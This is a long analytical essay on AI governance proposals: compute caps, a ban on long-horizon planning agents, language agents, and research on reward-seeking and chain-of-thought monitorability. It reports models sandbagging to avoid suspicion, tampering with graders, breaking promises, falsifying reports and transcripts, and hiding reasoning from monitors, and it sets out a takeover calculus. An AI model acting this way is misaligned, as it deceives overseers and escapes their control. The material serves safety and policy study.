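Inspections would also have a gap, because inspectors could visit a suspicious site in a member country only if every member of the Executive Council agreed. The Council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory, leaving the other to depend on satellites, spies and informants. The Americans and Russians carried out hundreds of inspections under the START I treaty despite deep distrust, which is somewhat encouraging, although missile silos are easier to count than rooms full of computers.

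Members could leave on 12 months' notice, provided they gave up or disabled their large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. North Korea left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and then tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions did not stop it.

### What happens when the cap comes off

Another objection, usually called the compute overhang, is that a cap may make AI progress more sudden when it ends. Factories keep making chips while the cap holds. Once it is lifted, developers can use all the accumulated chips at once, and new abilities arrive in a few months instead of over several years. People would have less time to adapt than if there had never been a cap.

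The hardware for a large jump in training compute already exists. On the drafters' assumptions, 100,000 H100 chips could perform 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap, in under 12 days. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts from 2024 and 2025 that the world's AI computing power would grow a hundredfold by 2030.

Scher and colleagues treat this mainly as a problem of "breakout", in which a country abandons the agreement and tries to build superintelligence before anyone can stop it. Their draft would let the Executive Council limit chip production to replacements and modest growth. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a stockpile shrinks unless factories replenish it. The restrictions on research would also slow the development of better algorithms.

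These measures should work fairly well if governments end the cap deliberately, since they could raise it in steps. The measures would help much less if the agreement collapsed, because every country with a large data centre could start a training run within days.

The treaty's collapse would be less dangerous if there were fewer AI chips. Barnett and colleagues describe a moratorium on making new ones, which rival states could easily check because production takes place in a few dozen advanced factories. Destroying the existing chips and closing the factories would go further, since a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this because people would lose the use of AI they already have. But preserving more of those benefits means a larger jump in AI development if the agreement fails.

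### The benefits forgone

The drafters admit that their agreement would deprive the world of useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the American lead, but say that people could keep using current models and developers could keep building narrow models.

Freezing general models would slow progress in medicine and engineering too, because developers often build specialised systems by adapting a general model. Scher and colleagues also thought it safe to leave existing models running because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to do much to advance AI research. But leading companies now use AI for a growing share of that research. If governments adopted the agreement today, they might have to monitor how people used existing models, which would make the ban more costly and intrusive than the one originally described.

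Whether the loss is worth bearing depends mostly on the chance of disaster. If superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, a figure the drafters use repeatedly, then decades of delay are a small loss by comparison. If the chance is one in a million, people would give up better medicines under the treaty for almost no reduction in risk.

### State power over research

Under the draft, members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, and each country would set penalties severe enough to deter its own scientists. In the United States, such a ban would also face constitutional limits on restricting speech.

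Both sides of this dispute cite the history of encryption. Scher and colleagues use American arms-export rules, which held back private work on encryption until 1996, as a precedent for controlling research. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan treat the same rules as a warning. The government opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. After courts and officials rolled back the restrictions, encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

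Kapoor and Narayanan expect controls on AI to escalate. Unlike enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and competitors can match the leading models within months. A government determined to keep AI from spreading would need to control downloadable models, then access to models over the internet, and perhaps where researchers may travel. Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of such controls to say where they would stop.

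Scher and colleagues set out their limits in some detail, though the treaty's technical agency could propose changes to which research is restricted. They also argue that the present course is worse for freedom, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might end up with more power than any government. However, the treaty would certainly create new powers over researchers to guard against a danger that is a forecast, and a government that doubted the forecast would have little reason to accept those powers.

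### Resilience as an alternative

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather build resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, laboratories that make DNA to order could screen for dangerous sequences, and governments could pay experts to find security flaws in the computers of hospitals, schools and power grids. These defences work against any attacker, whichever model they use. A ban on training depends on a single barrier, which could fail if one discovery made training much cheaper.

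They draw support from the history of computer security. For years, anyone could download programs that found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had better access to their own systems. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected way of managing AI risks.

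Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks require far fewer resources than any defence against them, and suggest biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have the new tools first. A superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody had prepared for.

The two sides disagree mostly about how likely superintelligence is. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting who can build powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence, and that spreading open models could release one. But they regard loss of control as speculative, and argue that a probability estimate such as 10% has no sound basis because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on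 the basis of a belief that reasonable people reject.

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the 10% figure is fair, but a risk that nobody can estimate could still be large. Resilience is a good alternative to a cap against criminals and terrorists, whose attacks still depend on materials, equipment and unprotected targets. It is weaker against an AI system that can work around defences faster than people can build them. Governments can also do much of both, since screening DNA orders does not weaken a treaty. The main conflict is over open models, which they would encourage and a cap would restrict.

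### What would make a cap unenforceable

Governments that are undecided can postpone a cap only if it will still work later. Barnett lists 15 developments that could prevent this and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse. Some have already happened:

| Development | Can governments reverse it? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms keep improving | Almost impossible | Happening |
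| Models gain ability from extra inference | Almost impossible | Has happened |
| A developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible | Depends on the definition |
| Chips spread too widely to track | Difficult | Partly happened |
| Developers can train large models across small, scattered sites | Difficult | Methods improving |
| Chip production spreads to many suppliers | Difficult | Has not happened |
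| Major powers refuse inspections | Reversible | Likely if asked today |

Better algorithms weaken a cap on training runs most lastingly, because nobody can make researchers forget a method. If algorithms keep improving without limit, training a dangerous model will eventually take only one consumer chip, and a cap will be useless. Reasoning models have also weakened the cap, but if reaching a dangerous ability takes a great deal of inference, a user might still need a large cluster that inspectors can watch.

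Most of the world's AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres, which makes the cap easier to enforce. But a thousand missing chips could be enough to break the cap, however small a share of the total they were.

It is harder to say whether anyone has already trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett's definition includes models that could directly cause a catastrophe, models that could substantially help to develop such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. A model that does much of the work of an AI researcher might already qualify under the broader part of this definition. If so, a ban on training would not be enough, and governments would also have to control how people used existing models.

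Barnett recommends cheaper steps that would keep the option of a cap open. Governments could require new AI chips to report their location, encourage small customers to rent chips instead of buying them, and restrict exports of chip-making equipment. They could also make developers report their models' abilities and protect employees who raise concerns. Narayanan and Kapoor support some of the same transparency measures, so a government could adopt those without deciding who is right about superintelligence.

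Tracking chips is more contentious, because it gives the state a means of control before anyone has agreed to use it. It will also take time. Barnett and colleagues rated the technology for chips to report their own location as unready in 2025, and inspectors would later need other ways to find every chip sold without it.

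## The proposal to ban capable long-term planning agents

A compute cap takes little account of what a developer is training a model to do. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposed a ban that depends on the aim of the training. It would prohibit developers from building AI agents that plan over long periods and are capable enough to escape human control. The lead author, Michael Cohen, researches AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio is a co-author.

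In 2024 the strongest language models got most of their ability from imitating human text. Reinforcement learning now contributes much more. This shift has produced better evidence about the danger the article describes, but it also means the ban would require giving up far more.

### The agents it would cover

The article defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to favour those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long period. The main example is a model trained by reinforcement learning on long tasks. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, Cohen said that some such agents would be harmless or even magnificent, but that nobody understands how to make them so.

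A model that only imitates people does not fit the definition. It writes what a person would probably write, even if other words would achieve more. Cohen accepts that predicting people very accurately might require greater than human intelligence, but the output would still be only about as effective as a person's. But a developer might retrain such a model to pursue a goal, which would let it use that intelligence to achieve more than a person could.

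The ban would therefore cover some models of a given design and not others. A developer can train the same network to imitate text or to pursue a goal, and the finished models look alike. An inspector can recognise a petrol leaf blower by sight, but would need the developer's training code and records to recognise a long-term planning agent.

### Why reward could set an agent against people

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to obtain reward, which people control and can withhold. If an agent could take over the system that assigns reward, it could give itself the highest score indefinitely, provided nobody interfered. Cohen argues that the chance of interference never falls to zero, so the agent would always gain by using more resources to reduce it. That use of resources could cause human extinction as a side effect.

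The length of the plan matters. Suppose an agent earns 0.9 points a day for doing its job, with a 1% chance each day that people switch it off for good. It can instead try to seize control of its reward. If it succeeds, it gets 1 point a day with no further risk, but it gets nothing if it fails.

| Days of reward the agent counts | Expected points from doing its job | Expected points from a takeover with a 50% chance of success | Expected points from a takeover with a 5% chance of success |
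|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 57 | 50 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 500 | 50 |

Only the agent with a 1,000-day planning horizon and a good chance of success gains by acting against its supervisors, so the proposal targets agents that are both long-term planners and highly capable.

Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne had made the argument more formally in an earlier paper. According to Cohen's summary for the Center for AI Policy, they assume that the agent can form theories about the world at least as well as people and gathers information when doing so is worthwhile. They also assume that it can experiment with its own reward signal at little loss, that it does not rule out in advance tampering with the signal as a way to succeed, and that a takeover is possible.

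The assumption about tampering is the easiest to doubt. Many people would refuse to enter a machine that fed them pleasant experiences for life, and Cohen concedes that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. Cohen still expects a very capable reinforcement learner to accept the equivalent, because learning to get reward in many settings favours open-mindedness about where reward comes from.

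### Why the ban would not wait for tests

The usual way to deal with a doubtful assumption is to test the finished system. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by Cohen's research centre, CHAI, says this is difficult because evaluators can see whether a system would escape human control only by giving it the opportunity.

Testers could offer an agent a fake opportunity to misbehave in a simulation, but this works only if the agent does not notice that it is fake. An agent that notices has a reason to behave well until its release. Cohen expects that such tests could succeed for years, and fill hundreds of papers, without showing how the first agent able to recognise them would behave. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) adds that an agent could behave well until a set date, by which time its developer would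 have released it.

### The ban and its supporting controls

Since tests cannot show which agents are too capable, regulators need a proxy. The *Science* article would treat an agent as dangerously capable if its developer used enough resources that it might have the dangerous abilities. It does not specify how much is enough, and Osogami notes that training compute is the only specific measure it suggests. The proposal therefore restricts agents by both method and size, so it would allow a small planning agent or a very large model that only imitated people.

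Cohen and colleagues propose supporting the ban with mandatory reporting and strict controls on the resources needed to build these agents. A regulator who watched only for finished agents would probably act too late, because a company that already has a strong pretrained model may need little more computation to build a capable agent. The main stage of R1's reinforcement learning, for example, took about 0.2% as many operations as its pretraining.

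The ban is meant to be temporary, and Cohen would relax it for any design that researchers can show to be safe. European crop law placed a similar requirement on new breeding techniques and blocked them, because only use could provide the safety record it demanded. Cohen's requirement is less circular, because researchers could still study weaker agents and could rely on theory as well as experience. But if weak agents reveal little about strong ones, as Cohen argues, researchers could show that a design is safe only through theory, and Cohen says they do not even have a roadmap for producing that theory.

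### Measuring whether models seek reward

An agent can learn behaviour that earns reward without pursuing reward itself. In a well-known experiment, a game-playing agent rewarded for reaching a coin learned to run to the right, where the coin always was. A language model might likewise learn to write good code, or it might learn to work out what its automated grader will score highly, and the two look the same in training.

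Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one style of Python code and users who prefer another, and the other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The documents never described how AI models respond, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks and calculated:

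gap = log-odds of style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B − log-odds of style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers chose harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither option was better.

The researchers tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It identified the right target in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. Although the researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, the result is a reason to trust changes in the gap more than its absolute size.

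### The o3 results

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented EU law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase was large on some tasks and uncertain on others.

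Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its coding task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks and leaders who want honesty, and the other set reversed this.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
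|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | About 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | About 68 |

So the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, though it comes from one company's run. OpenAI's released models also go through safety training, which these versions did not. Outside OpenAI, the results are mixed. Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained two open models to cheat on tests. The average shift in coding style towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

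*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the work on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. This was a pseudonymous researcher's project for a training course, and Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, so the result does not refute the original finding. But it suggests that a developer can use reinforcement learning without producing a reward-seeker.

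### From pleasing the grader to taking control

Some AI behaviour falls between pleasing a grader and seizing control of it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models trained in flawed environments often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to, in tests that included tampering with the reward. In some of Højmark and colleagues' tests, versions of o3 looked for or read the grading program in up to a third of attempts. They also cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

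These models cheated within a single task. The argument for the ban depends on an agent pursuing reward far into the future, which no experiment described here tested. An agent that counts reward only until the end of its task is in the top row of the takeover table, where obedience yields more reward. Most released models also receive no further reward once training ends. A model might still pursue a good score now to protect some later goal, and the o3 experiments cannot distinguish that from pursuing the score for its own sake.

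Evidence that models recognise tests is stronger. OpenAI reports that by the end of the o3 run, the model reasoned about evaluation so elaborately that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in an alignment test. Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to detect such awareness. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of attention to graders in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the instructions nor the written reasoning mentioned grading.

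A model that recognises a test may still behave badly in it. OpenAI describes models that correctly identify an alignment test and then guess wrongly about what it rewards. Reward-seeking can therefore show up in tests, at least for now. The invented documents also avoid part of Cohen's objection, because the evaluator changes what the model has learned instead of having to stage a convincing fake opportunity. The researchers found no clear case of a model doubting the documents, though a more capable model might doubt them.

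### What a limit on size leaves out

Training compute does not record what a developer trained a model to do. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, present a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across many environments. Seeking reward is one of them. (An environment is a set of tasks with its own rules and scoring.)

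Suppose a developer can run a million practice attempts. If it spreads them over 10 environments, the model makes 100,000 attempts in each and can learn tricks that work only there. If it spreads them over 10,000 environments, the model makes only 100 attempts in each. Working out what the grader rewards could help in every attempt either way, so it has a larger advantage over those tricks when training is varied. Varied training also favours useful general skills, such as careful reasoning, so it need not produce a reward-seeker.

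The two training programmes would use the same number of operations, so a compute threshold would apply equally to both. A cap might even make matters worse, because developers who cannot use more compute have more reason to improve their models through better and more varied training. The cap would still help by limiting how capable the models became, since a reward-seeker too weak to escape control mostly causes minor problems.

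The draft treaty's separate limit on post-training is closer to the source of the problem, but it also doesn't account for the variety of tasks. Regulators could more easily expand existing reports to cover how much compute went to reinforcement learning, how many environments were used, and how long the tasks lasted. None of these figures has been shown to measure danger, so they would justify a reporting requirement much better than a ban.

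### Objections to the ban

The most practical objection is that developers now train commercial models in much the way the article warned about. In *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, Zhang and Khattab (2026) say developers collect ever more environments and train models over ever longer horizons. They attribute this to the models' weakness at combining familiar skills to solve new problems, which forces developers to train for each new domain.

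Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, puts the number of environments at about a million and says that reinforcement learning now generally uses more compute than pretraining. Reflection AI's Beam, for instance, was pretrained for less than four weeks on 6,144 chips, then trained with reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 chips of the same type, so reinforcement learning took at least 1.7 times as much chip time as pretraining. By contrast, all of R1's post-training took about 5% as much chip time as its pretraining.

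In 2024, a ban might have stopped a method before companies depended on it. Today, depending on the capability level at which it applied, it could outlaw the leading coding agents and many of their successors. Cohen admits that the ban would catch some harmless systems, since nobody can tell in advance which ones are dangerous. Banning harmless systems would now do much more harm than it would have in 2024.

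The definition also does not say how many hours or months count as a "long" period. A developer that trains a model to repair software in a day can say it designed the model for short tasks, even if customers later use it to run a year-long project. Lawmakers could limit the length of training tasks, but skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. Lawmakers would also have to decide how to treat models trained to imitate a banned agent's output, and language agents, which can also make long plans.

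Finally, trained models do not necessarily pursue reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that training might favour, and calls it far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers can try to discourage these motives with inoculation prompting, which means explicitly permitting a shortcut during training so that taking it does not teach the model to defy instructions.

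Cohen argues that developers should have to show that a very capable agent of this kind is safe, because humanity might not recover from the first failure. He does not claim that every such agent would be dangerous. One of Wang and colleagues' conditions for a rule against a technique is that the risk be attributable to it. The o3 results make it easier to attribute reward-seeking to reinforcement learning, but they are much weaker evidence that reward-seeking would lead to a takeover, which is what supporters of a ban on a whole commercial method most need to establish.

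### Scientist AI and other safer designs

A ban is easier to accept if developers have something else to build. One of Cohen's designs, Boxed Myopic AI, keeps reinforcement learning but removes the long planning horizon. The agent works with a person in a sealed room and counts only the reward it receives before the door opens. Nothing it does to the outside world can affect that reward, so it has no reason to influence it. Cohen concedes that such an agent would be inconvenient for many businesses.

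Bengio prefers an AI system that does not act at all. He, Cohen and others described this "Scientist AI" in a February 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part of the system would propose theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. If a researcher asked whether a drug would work, the system should weigh competing explanations without favouring an answer that pleased the researcher or advanced a plan.

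Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for other companies' agents. Before an agent acted, the system would estimate the chance of serious harm, and a program would block the action if the estimate was too high. This use does not depend on a ban, and it may be easier to persuade people to adopt it.

The 2025 paper described a research plan, not a working competitor to the leading models. Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build the system, with about $30 million, less than a fifth of the estimated price of one final training run at the American compute threshold.

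Besides funding, Scientist AI faces competition from agents. Customers pay agents to finish work, whereas Scientist AI would only answer questions and leave the work to the customer. Customers could automate the work by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and having software carry it out, but the result would be a planning agent. A ban on such agents would make Scientist AI more competitive, but only where governments enforced it.

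### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, shares Cohen's fear of agents that escape control but proposes a technology-neutral rule, which would regulate how agents operate regardless of how developers built them. The rule would limit the number of actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. Developers can screen out individually harmful actions, but nobody can be confident in the safety of a sequence of thousands or millions of actions chosen to reach a goal.

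In the simplest version, regulators would allow sequences of up to T actions once experience had shown that sequences of up to T − 1 were very safe. Osogami prefers this to a limit on inference compute, partly because agents can store and reuse results, which makes it unclear where one run ends. Actions are also easier to observe than their effects on the world, since the agent's software can record them.

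The rule would cover a language agent built on a small model, which a compute threshold misses. It would also allow long training runs if people stayed involved when the model was in use. But counting actions has some of the same problems as counting compute. A single action might be a mouse click or the launch of a program that does a week's work. An agent could leave notes for its next permitted sequence, and a person who approves hundreds of sequences a day may stop reading them.

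Raising the limit gradually would also be slow. If regulators started at 100 actions and raised the limit by 10% after each monthly review, they would need about eight years to reach a million. Raising it faster would give them less experience at each limit, and a patient agent might do nothing wrong until the limit was high enough for it to succeed.

The limit also applies only when somebody uses the agent. A company might enforce it on its own computers, but nobody could enforce it on a downloaded copy. And it would not stop a developer from training an agent that could escape the limit, which is the step that Cohen and colleagues want to prevent.

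## Favouring systems built from repeated calls to smaller models

Some researchers think governments should encourage language agents, a kind of planning agent, rather than ban them. If much of an agent's ability comes from the program that repeatedly calls the language model, the model can stay fairly small, and people can read the agent's stored plans to see what it intends to do. A government could favour such systems over ever larger single models through lighter regulation or more research funding. Compute thresholds already favour them slightly, because repeated calls use inference compute, which the thresholds do not count.

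### How a language agent works

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made a detailed case for these systems in 2023, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled with language agents. Each agent starts with a written backstory that gives its job, relationships and goals. A program then takes it through a loop:

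1. **Observe.** The program describes the agent's surroundings in words and adds the description to a file of memories.
2. **Remember.** The language model scores the memories for importance and picks out those that matter now. It also draws general conclusions from them, which go into the same file.
3. **Plan.** The model uses the selected memories to write a plan for the day.
4. **Act.** The agent carries out the plan, and the model revises it if something unexpected happens.

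One agent, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election. It spent the day asking neighbours for their votes, and by evening the whole town was discussing its chances. The parameters of the underlying model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, did not change during the day, so everything the agent learned went into the file.

### Goals written in English

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents avoid three problems with other AI systems. One is that reinforcement learning requires designers to express a goal as a numerical reward, which they often get wrong. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to turn the red brick upside down instead. A designer can simply tell a language agent to stack the bricks, and its model has enough common sense built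 in not to treat flipping one over as stacking.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys in a setting with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to a setting with many keys and few chests, it pursued keys as well as chests. A language agent that knows what keys are for should stop collecting them once it has enough.

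The remaining problem is that nobody can identify a neural network's goals from its parameters. A language agent's goals and plans are easier to inspect because they are written in files that anyone can read, and a weaker AI system could scan those files for signs of danger. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that the model inside the agent stays opaque, but they compare it to the human brain. People can usually give reasons for their actions even though their brains are opaque too.

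The arguments about goals were stronger in 2023, before developers relied so heavily on reinforcement learning to train the models themselves. Now, even if a designer writes the agent's goal in plain English, the underlying model may have learned to seek reward.

### The claim of a tenfold reduction

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that language agents should cut the estimated risk of losing control of AI by roughly a factor of ten. They start from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of that risk if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a broad, human-like range of abilities. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of four steps, with each probability conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

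They judge that language agents make two of these steps "very substantially" less likely and another "moderately" less likely. In their main example, "very substantially" means one-tenth as likely and "moderately" means half as likely. The last column below is a variation on that example which assumes that reading an agent's files does not help people stop it.

| Step | Carlsmith | With language agents | With language agents, if their files are no help |
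|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Some systems seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Overall risk** | **About 10%** | **0.05%** | **0.5%** |

The main example therefore gives a 200-fold reduction, not a tenfold one. In a more cautious example, a very substantial cut is a half and a moderate cut is a quarter, which brings the risk down to 1.9%, a reduction of about fivefold. The general formula is:

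total reduction = (very substantial reduction)² × moderate reduction

The "very substantial" figure determines most of the result because it is squared. Changing it from 10 to 2 divides the result by 25. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini chose these numbers for illustration and did not base them on measurements.

One of the two large cuts also assumes that people can catch a dangerous agent by reading what it writes. Without that cut, the 200-fold reduction becomes 20-fold, and the fivefold reduction in the cautious example becomes less than threefold. Researchers have since begun to measure how far an agent's written text can be trusted.

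### Bounded services and understandable parts

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler had already questioned the assumption that very advanced AI would be a single agent. He described a future in which people use many AI services, each with a bounded task. A translation service, for example, takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. It might need superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to translate well, but it doesn't need to plan for anything after the translation is finished.

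Developing new services would itself be a service, so AI could speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself. Some services could criticise what others proposed. Drexler suggested that guidelines prescribing this structure could make the path to superintelligence safer without slowing competition.

Drexler's rule would limit a system's task rather than its size, so it supports narrow tasks more than it supports small models. An enormous translation model would comply, but a small model told to make as much money as possible over the next year would not.

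Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, came closer to recommending smaller models. In 2023 he argued that language agents are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, because people can understand the task each part performs and the messages that pass between the parts. Better agents also let developers reach a given level of ability with weaker models, which he thought were less likely to have hidden aims.

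Christiano also worried that if companies spent billions on models and little on agents, somebody could later make a sudden, large and cheap improvement by building better agents. He guessed that speeding up AI by a day through work on agents would slow it by about half a day later. But he was unsure whether faster progress on agents was good overall, and he strongly discouraged people from pursuing it as a safety strategy. His argument was mainly for publishing what agents can do, so it gives little support to subsidising their development.

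Critics replied that developers would train agents end to end on long tasks, and that the agents would gradually lose their understandable division of labour. Christiano expected such training to make only a marginal difference to performance. The critics were right about where developers would put their effort, since reinforcement learning now takes a much larger share of training compute than it did then.

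### The model inside the loop

A language agent may be dangerous if its underlying model has aims of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine an advanced model that is asked to plan a Valentine's Day party and writes a plan that secretly serves its own goals. They doubt this would happen, because nobody tells the model that its words control an agent. And since the model's parameters stay fixed, it would have to store any long-term plot in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

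The first reply is weaker than it once was, because developers now train models specifically to act as agents. Models also often recognise their situation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research tested the model, released in September 2026, and found that its written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high effort setting and 51% at the maximum.

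The July incident in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems also weakens the reply about memory. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a September 2026 commentary, quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the incident. Greenblatt says the models were very interested in interfering with their transcripts and faked some of their calls to software tools. A record is much less useful as evidence if the agent can falsify it. Even so, the investigators relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, so readable text was still valuable in a real emergency.

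Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest two safeguards. An older, trusted model could grade each plan for danger, or the agent could act only when ten copies of its model recommended the same plan. The older model is the better choice, because ten copies of one model are likely to share its flaws.

Combining models adds risks even if each works well alone. Drexler accepts that a set of services could reproduce the behaviour of a single powerful agent, and expects harmful interactions between services to be routine. The chance of a serious mistake also grows with the number of calls. If each call has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious mistake that nothing later corrects, a task that takes 1,000 calls has a 63% chance of containing at least one.

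Language agents might also meet situations unlike anything in their training data. A commenter on the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper asked whether such agents would have to wait for people to invent the concepts they lacked. In the published version, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider an agent that is mining the seabed, out of contact with people, when it discovers intelligent life that the mining harms. They admit that the agent might keep mining, but reply that a person might too, and that the agent's reasons would probably still be readable.

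### Whether written reasoning drives the answer

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before it answers. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added remarks such as "I think the answer is (B)" to questions they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. The models sometimes gave the suggested answer with a plausible argument that didn't mention the remark. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were not very worried, because GPT-4 did not make these errors when they tried similar prompts and because they expected agents to receive unbiased prompts. But agents now read web pages and emails written by people who may want to influence them.

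*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for a model's written reasoning to be faithful. The reasoning must be enough to determine the answer, and it must include everything in the question that affected the answer. Changing the reasoning must also change the answer, since otherwise the model may have reached its answer without using what it wrote.

Researchers often test this by planting a hint, as Turpin did. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues as further evidence that models frequently follow such hints without mentioning them. It also cites 2026 work that found models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

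Other results are more encouraging. Reasoning tends to be faithful when a model cannot do the task without it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1, were substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason, but the comparison used only one kind of hint and one set of questions.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had a language model grade written reasoning on whether a person could follow it and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly on difficult problems. High scores show that the text contains a workable argument, but not that the model used it. Emmons and colleagues say their method does not replace tests of models that try to evade oversight.

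*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), from November, finds that the final step from reasoning to answer is less faithful when the model is less certain of the answer. The correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and sets of questions. Faithfulness was not consistently linked to correctness, so a regulator cannot treat a model's accuracy as evidence that its stated reasons are the real ones.

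### Whether training makes reasoning less reliable

OpenAI has published unusually detailed measurements of how easily Astra can be monitored through its reasoning. In its tests, a second model reads Astra's reasoning on a task and answers a question about it, such as whether a hint changed Astra's answer or whether Astra cheated on a coding problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

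Most of the decline came from Astra writing less, and sometimes almost nothing. When it wrote more, the gap largely closed in several tests. But in two of them, planted information changed Astra's answers while its written reasoning gave other reasons that appeared independent of that information. Turpin's finding therefore still applies to a leading model in 2026, despite the hope that it no longer applied to newer models.

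OpenAI also measured how well its models can control the form of their reasoning, for example by alternating capital and small letters when told to. A model that can do this might also be able to leave out incriminating thoughts. Among passages of reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, the models followed the instruction at these rates:

| Model | Reasoning that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
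| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise what Astra wrote in its reasoning, and it is still looking for the cause. Training can apparently make written reasoning less trustworthy unintentionally, though this is one company's experience. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

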